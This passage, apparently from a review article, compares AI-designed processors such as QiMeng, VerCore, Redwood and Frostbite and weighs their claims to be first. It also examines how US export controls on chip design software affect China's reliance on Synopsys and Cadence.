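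A common objection to VerCore is that open-source RISC-V cores were probably in the language models' training data. Krishna and colleagues call the objection specious, but their test of a second system, Design Conductor 2.0, is better evidence against it. They asked it to build an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method that compresses a language model's record of the text it has already processed. To their knowledge, nobody had built hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent had no finished design to copy, though it did have the research paper and an existing software version.

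The 80-hour run used 12 times as many tokens as VerCore. Much of the effort went into investigating small numerical differences between the hardware and the software version. Most were acceptable results of using numbers with fewer bits, but the agent had to check each one in case it was a bug. One was a bug, in which a unit for calculating exponentials used a formula that was too inaccurate for some inputs, and the agent replaced it. Limited computing power restricted the full test to a context of 64 tokens, far less than the accelerator would handle in normal use.

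The amount of human guidance varied with the task. To add a new function to an existing network switch, Krishna and colleagues specified where each new unit should go, how many adders it should have and what should happen when two units finished at the same time. They found that human review had become the main bottleneck.

*Micius-Flash* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller circuit designed by a 27-billion-parameter model trained for engineering work. The circuit is a Sobel filter, which finds edges in an image by comparing the brightness of neighbouring pixels. The model received a specification of the circuit's structure, wrote the HDL code and a separate reference program, and compared their outputs. The first layout was too slow because of delays in the arithmetic and the wires. The model then revised the code, dividing the arithmetic into pipeline stages and adjusting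 the control signals to match. The new layout met its timing target at 100 MHz and passed the final checks. The filter is much easier to design than a processor because it repeats one fixed calculation, but the example shows a model changing the logic to fix a problem in the layout.

The plan in QiMeng's system paper relies on searching across design stages, but QiMeng's two processors do not demonstrate this. By contrast, the VerCore agent and Micius-Flash both revised their HDL code in response to timing results from finished layouts.

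In August 2026, the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood as the first fully AI-designed chip that runs AI models. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's system took less than two weeks to produce and verify the logic and write the software. Redwood runs on an FPGA. The company says it outperforms NVIDIA's Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar devices, but Peddie (2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

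The same company announced a more original design, Frostbite, in November. People chose 25 test programs that the processor should run well, and agents developed the architecture without a starting design, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). The agents chose interaction nets, an idea from 1990 in which a program is a web of connected nodes that the processor rewrites in pairs. The processor can rewrite many pairs at once because the rewrites do not interfere.

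In simulation, a group of four Frostbite units was on average 4.59 times as efficient as a simple conventional core. The factor was 6.02 on the ten programs the agents had used for tuning and 3.83 on the other 15, so tuning explains part of the advantage. Frostbite cannot run existing x86 or Arm software, and the company has not manufactured it. Still, the agents chose the processor's basic structure, whereas the QiMeng team chose a standard instruction set and, for the second processor, the overall plan.

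### Agents in commercial design tools

The large EDA companies have concentrated on the stages that QiMeng leaves to existing software. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two established products. Synopsys DSO.ai uses reinforcement learning to choose settings for placing cells, distributing the clock signal and routing wires. Cadence Cerebrus applies what it has learned from one design to the next. Both usually search within a range of settings that people have defined.

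OpenLayout, a system by Li and colleagues, uses language-model agents to run layout tools, read the tools' reports and change the settings or scripts. It starts from a finished netlist, so it does not design logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 18.9% of the team's benchmark by itself and 84.4% as part of OpenLayout, which gives it written advice from experienced engineers. Much of this gain therefore comes from human expertise that the team collected in advance.

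Synopsys has since announced Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents that can work with customers' own models and data. The company plans to make it generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). The startup Cognichip promises to cut design times from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Both companies are describing their own products, so these claims are weaker evidence than a published design that others can inspect.

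### Which claims to be first hold up

The table compares the systems by the main evidence for each. "Layout" means a finished design that no factory has yet made.

| System | What went in | What it produced automatically | What people did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QiMeng-CPU-v1 | Input-output examples | Logic of the core | Chose the storage cells, supplied the simulator, completed the chip | Manufactured chip |
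| QiMeng-CPU-v2 | Examples and a plan for three predictors | Logic of the core and predictors | Chose the overall structure | FPGA tests, simulated speed |
| Mohammed's processors | A description or blueprint | HDL code and tests | Approved repairs and edited code | One core on an FPGA |
| VerCore | 219 words and a simulator | Everything from HDL code to layout | Set the structure and targets | Layout and simulation |
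| Tokyo core | A simple working core | HDL code, tests and FPGA versions | Suggested major features, approved work | Speed measured on an FPGA |
| ChipOmni's processor | A written specification | Everything from HDL code to layout | Divided the task into three levels | Layout and simulation |
| Redwood | An architectural specification | HDL code, tests and software | Wrote the specification | AI models running on an FPGA |

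QiMeng's best claim to a first is narrow. Its method generated the logic of the QiMeng-CPU-v1 core without an engineer writing the HDL code, and none of the earlier work described above produced a whole processor this way. The team sent the chip to the factory in December 2021, before Chip-Chat or ChatCPU existed. The academy's broader claim, to the first fully automated chip design system, does not match what existed in June 2025, when the planned system was unfinished and its processors did not start from a written request.

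Krishna and colleagues say VerCore was, to their knowledge, the first complete, working CPU that an autonomous agent built from a specification to a finished layout. They do not discuss QiMeng, but their claim is compatible with QiMeng's because QiMeng-CPU-v1 started from examples and its developers handled the physical design separately. VerCore covered more stages, but nobody has tested it as a chip.

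*ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do a computer architect's work, gives a reason for caution about all of these claims. A strong final design may be due to the agent's design ability, or to the range of options, simulators and feedback that people supplied. Agents can already improve real designs when people provide this setup. For both ChipOmni and QiMeng-CPU-v1, "no human intervention" usually refers to the period after the setup is complete.

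Most outside commentary on QiMeng consists of short comparisons in the press. Halfacree, in *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design*, wrote cautiously that the chip "is positioned as" the first fully functional CPU designed by AI. Tom's Hardware notes that QiMeng and Design Conductor use different methods, but wrongly states that no AI-designed chip exists as physical silicon. Other designers have said little about QiMeng's processors. Itoh and Kadomoto list ChatCPU among earlier work but omit QiMeng. *ChipOmni* cites the QiMeng team's Perspective on the remaining challenge of coordinating a whole design flow, but does not assess the team's results.

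### Learning from examples or writing code

QiMeng's processors and the agents' processors tend to contain different kinds of error. A language model can write an equality test as `a == b`, which is correct for every pair of numbers, whereas QiMeng's BSD method can miss the rare equal pairs if it relies on random examples. But the BSD method learns the processor as a single function, so it cannot make the mistake Mohammed's agent made of giving the same instruction different codes in two modules.

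Both approaches rely on a correct model of the processor. QiMeng's method learns the logic from the model's outputs, while the agents mostly use a model to check code they have already written. An error in the model can end up in the design, and an error that appears only in rare cases can go undetected if no test covers them. The strongest correctness result from either approach is for the predictors in QiMeng-CPU-v2, which a solver can check for every possible input. None of the agent-designed processors discussed here has had its whole core checked this way.

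Cheng and colleagues argue that their method completely eliminates manual programming and verification, which take up more than 60% to 80% of design time and resources. The method does remove the programming, but someone still has to verify that the finished circuit is correct. Krishna and colleagues found in the agents' records that verification and meeting the timing target used the most tokens.

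Agents' designs are much easier to edit than a BSD processor, which is a huge network of nodes with no comments or module names to guide an engineer. To add an instruction to a BSD processor, the team would probably update the simulator and generate the logic again. Agents write ordinary HDL code, so an engineer or agent can change just the relevant lines. The Tokyo agents repaired their slow core this way, and Design Conductor 2.0 added its new function to a switch that other people had written.

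Knowledge of existing designs is a great advantage in designing multipliers. VerCore has a fast multiplier built from techniques that human designers developed decades ago, which its language models had presumably learned about in training. QiMeng-CPU-v1 and v2 have no multiplier, a circuit that decision diagrams handle badly.

QiMeng's computing may have cost less than Design Conductor's. Generating the logic for QiMeng's first processor took about 13,600 core-hours, or around $700 at a cloud price of five cents each. Design Conductor used many tens of billions of tokens for VerCore, including those for tests and several layouts. Even at one dollar per million tokens, 30 billion would cost $30,000. Mohammed's processors took only about a million tokens each, but they were simpler and an engineer helped with the debugging.

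For new kinds of chip, the most important difference is what each approach needs at the start. The BSD method suits an established instruction set because a good simulator already exists for it. An agent can start from a written description and build its own reference program, as Micius-Flash did for the image filter. But the description may omit something important, and an agent that misunderstands it can make the same mistake in both the design and the test.

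The academy's recent work has moved towards the agents' approach. QiMeng-ChipV-RTL uses general-purpose language models to write and repair HDL code, and the framework in the Perspective has a language model operate standard design tools. ChipOmni works in a similar way and has produced a complete layout. The BSD method could still be useful inside such a system. An agent could, for example, write the behaviour of a logic block as a program and then use BSD to generate the block, but none of these groups has published a processor made that way.

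## What QiMeng changes in China's dependence on foreign design software

QiMeng replaces little of the chip design software that Synopsys and Cadence sell. It mostly automates work that engineers do by hand, and its first processor went through commercial design software before it was manufactured. Many reports still presented QiMeng as China's answer to the United States, which was blocking sales of chip design software to China when the system became news. Chang and Li, in *China rolls out AI chip design system 'Qimeng'*, called it a major move toward depending less on US tools, and TrendForce wrote that it hinted at less reliance on Synopsys and Cadence.

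### The case for QiMeng as an answer to export controls

China buys most of its chip design (EDA) software from three companies that the US government can restrict. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA operates from the United States but has a German parent. Morgan Stanley estimated that the three took 82% of EDA revenue in China in 2024, according to a June 2025 South China Morning Post story that a user reposted on SemiWiki. TrendForce estimated their share of the world market at about 75% in 2021, as reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*.

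A Chinese system that turned a written request into a finished layout would remove the need for much of the foreign design software. QiMeng-CPU-v1 suggests that part of this is possible. A machine generated its logic, its instruction set needs no foreign licence, and Chinese factories offer the 65-nanometre process it uses. Such a system would be useful even if its chips never matched the world's best, because cars, appliances and factory equipment mostly use chips made with older processes. The original plan for the Hardware Design Agent would have gone further by bypassing the usual design steps that the American tools support.

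However, the team sent its first processor to be manufactured more than three years before the 2025 restrictions, so the programme did not begin as a response to them. In *让AI自己设计芯片*, published in the Chinese press at the launch, Wu and Gu (2025) gave a different motive: China has far too few processor designers to meet the growing demand for specialised chips. QiMeng's methods are much better suited to that shortage than to the restrictions.

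### The restrictions of May 2025 and the rules since

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, wrote to the three companies in late May 2025. Cadence's letter was dated 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025).

The letters required a licence to supply common types of EDA software and technology if any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere else. As Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains, BIS normally uses such letters to restrict sales to particular customers. This time it treated the whole country as a military risk. Chinese companies could keep using software they had already installed, but suppliers could not send them updates or patches.

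The ban was also a bargaining move, imposed because China was slow to approve exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, and Synopsys began restoring access (Synopsys, 2025). Cadence did the same, and BIS also lifted the restrictions on Siemens (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The ban had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys. Because it ended 22 days after the first press report on QiMeng, much of the coverage described a restriction that was soon lifted.

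Narrower rules remained in force in December 2026. One, in effect since October 2022, controls software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors (BIS, 2022). In these transistors, the gate, the electrode that switches the current, surrounds the channel that carries it. Samsung adopted them for its 3-nanometre process and TSMC for its 2-nanometre one. A similar rule covers some software for packages that combine several chips.

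Suppliers also need a licence to sell to organisations on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. In July 2025, BIS fined Cadence $95 million for supplying design tools and technology to listed organisations. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to developers of supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes. QiMeng's closest industrial partner, the AI chip company Cambricon, has been on the list since December 2022.

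Most other Chinese designers can buy most EDA software again. Synopsys earned $707 million in China in the nine months to July 2026, up from $579 million a year earlier, although its purchase of the engineering software company Ansys probably explains part of the rise. The ban still gave China a strong reason to develop its own tools, because it showed that the US government could stop sales within days.

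### Automating the engineer's work

Engineers write the hardware code that EDA programs take as input. QiMeng's BSD method replaces this manual coding, and its language models do the same for smaller modules. A company that adopted them would need fewer engineers for each design but could still need most of its EDA licences.

QiMeng might increase the need for design software licences. An automated search for a faster circuit has to measure each candidate, which usually means running synthesis and timing analysis again. A program could try a thousand versions where an engineer may compare a handful. Commercial licences often limit how many copies of a tool can run at once, so a large search could cost more.

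The table shows how much of the first processor came from QiMeng.

| Stage | QiMeng's contribution | What else the team used |
|---|---|---|
| Logic of the core | Generated all of it | A simulator or existing CPU for the correct outputs |
| Verification | Tested the diagram on samples as it grew | Tests on FPGAs, then Linux and benchmarks on the chip |
| Logic synthesis | None | Commercial tools |
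| Physical design | None | A back-end flow that ran from scripts |
| Rest of the chip | None | Separate circuits for the clock, Ethernet and SD cards |
| Manufacture | None | An unnamed factory with a 65-nanometre process |

In their 2023 paper, Cheng and colleagues present this compatibility as an advantage. They write that existing tools such as Synopsys Design Compiler can optimise the method's output, and that the method works well with Formality, another Synopsys product, which checks whether two versions of a circuit behave alike.

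The QiMeng team says only that "commercial tools" produced the netlist for the manufactured chip. But the netlist used GTECH, Synopsys's own library of generic gates, so the team probably used Synopsys's Design Compiler, one of the American products that QiMeng was supposed to make less necessary. The paper gives no clue to who made the programs that placed the gates and routed the wires.

The team also used other foreign products. It generated the logic on computers with Intel Xeon processors and tested the second processor on a board from Xilinx, an American company now owned by AMD. It trained CodeV-R1 on Nvidia chips, and QiMeng-ChipV-RTL got its best published score with Claude, an American language model.

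The BSD method does not require American EDA software. It produces ordinary Verilog, which a Chinese tool or an open-source one such as Yosys could turn into a netlist. The team has not reported making a chip entirely with such tools. A 65-nanometre processor made that way would be good evidence of independence, but the credit would belong mainly to the people who built the synthesis and layout software, since engineers could put handwritten Verilog through the same tools.

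QiMeng's later framework, described in the Perspective, does not remove the dependence either, because it uses a language model to direct existing EDA tools. If those tools are American, another ban would stop their updates, no matter how well the model could operate them. Replacing the tools is difficult partly because chip factories supply detailed rules and electrical models for each manufacturing process and test particular tools against them. Customers will not trust a new program's final checks until factories cooperate with its developer in the same way.

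QiMeng's software tools may do more to reduce China's dependence on foreign AI chips than its processors do to reduce dependence on foreign design software. QiMeng-Xpiler translates Nvidia code for Cambricon's chips, which could make it easier for Chinese companies to switch to domestic AI chips, even if those chips' designers still used Synopsys software.

### Manufacturing and the 3-nanometre report

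A better circuit design can get more work out of a given manufacturing process, but it cannot make the process itself more advanced. Factories print circuits with light, and the wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be:

smallest line width ≈ k₁ · λ / NA

λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures the width of the cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ depends on the printing technique and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure of evenly spaced lines. The best machines of the older type use 193-nanometre light with an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5-nanometre light with an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres.

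The names of manufacturing processes no longer match real dimensions. The finest wires in a 28-nanometre process are about 45 nanometres wide, so the older machines can print them in one exposure. In a 3-nanometre process they are roughly 12 nanometres wide, and the older machines can print them only by building up each layer in several steps, which costs more and leaves more room for error. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines, and export controls have kept them out of China.

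The report that QiMeng would move to 3 nanometres seems to come from a single article. On 13 June 2025, TrendForce, citing EE Times China, wrote that the team planned to take QiMeng to advanced processes "like 3nm" and to work more closely with factories. The plan does not seem to appear in the team's own papers.

QiMeng does not seem to have reduced China's dependence on foreign design software by early December 2026. In the abstract of their 2026 review, Guan and colleagues name only two processors, QiMeng-CPU-v1 and QiMeng-CPU-v2, and the team has not reported a finished chip for QiMeng-CPU-v2.

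A 3-nanometre QiMeng chip would also increase China's dependence on foreign suppliers. The logic could move to a new process, but the team would need layout software approved for that process and, in practice, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. US rules make it harder to have the chip made there. If the designer lacks approved or authorised status, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre processor unless it can show otherwise. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves the factory fewer ways to show this when the designer is in China or certain other countries.

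The change took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also depends on where a designer's parent company is headquartered. The presumption covers processes of roughly 16 nanometres and below, so it does not affect the two processors QiMeng has designed so far.

A commercial chip needs more than correct logic, even when it is made with an older manufacturing process. TrendForce, citing Tech Wire Asia, warns that designers must also plan for heat, electromagnetic safety, manufacturing yield (the share of chips that work) and reliability over many years. The QiMeng team has published no yield or long-term reliability results for its first processor.

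### Use by Chinese companies

No company seems to have announced a commercial chip designed with QiMeng's tools, or a product that contains either of the two QiMeng processors. According to the South China Morning Post, the developers said QiMeng could design a custom chip for self-driving cars in days. They have not published such a chip.

Cambricon is the company most closely connected to QiMeng. Its founder, Tianshi Chen, is Yunji Chen's brother and co-wrote the 2023 paper on the first processor. Cambricon researchers also helped develop Xpiler, but the company does not appear to have said whether its engineers or customers use the tool in their ordinary work.

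The Chinese Academy of Sciences has been promoting a different processor to industry, a high-performance RISC-V core called Xiangshan. It presented Xiangshan at a forum in Beijing in March 2026, together with an operating system called openRuyi. Bao Yungang, deputy director of the Institute of Computing Technology, said companies already used Xiangshan in AI, cloud computing and industrial control. The academy's account does not mention QiMeng, although the same institute leads both projects. The academy said it had more than 600 researchers working on RISC-V hardware and 400 on software, so automated design had not replaced a large human team.

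Xiangshan also contributes more directly to independence than QiMeng's processors do, because companies can use its core without paying a foreign supplier for one. They still need EDA software to turn it into a chip.

Chinese EDA companies are the more obvious replacements for Synopsys and Cadence. Yicai Global reported that their shares rose when the US restrictions became known in May 2025. The largest, Empyrean Technology, sells conventional design software and has been adding AI agents to it. *AI agents have quadrupled the speed of chip development in China* (Alexandrova, 2026) reports a fourfold speedup from agents in Chinese EDA software. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks became faster and how the speedup was measured. Nothing published seems to connect Empyrean's agents with QiMeng.

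The city of Beijing announced a broader plan in August 2026 that covers chip design, manufacturing, packaging, testing, equipment and materials, according to *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging* (Li, 2026). Local authorities describe it as China's first policy devoted to AI for chip production. The Institute of Computing Technology is in Beijing and works on chip design software, so QiMeng could plausibly benefit. There is no sign so far that the plan funds or adopts QiMeng.

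The American companies are adding AI to their tools too. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys announced an agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model for automating chip design. Its chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, then told Nikkei Asia that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build similar tools for China, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作* (2026). Chinese designers who adopted those tools could automate much more of their work, but they would still depend on software that the US government can restrict.
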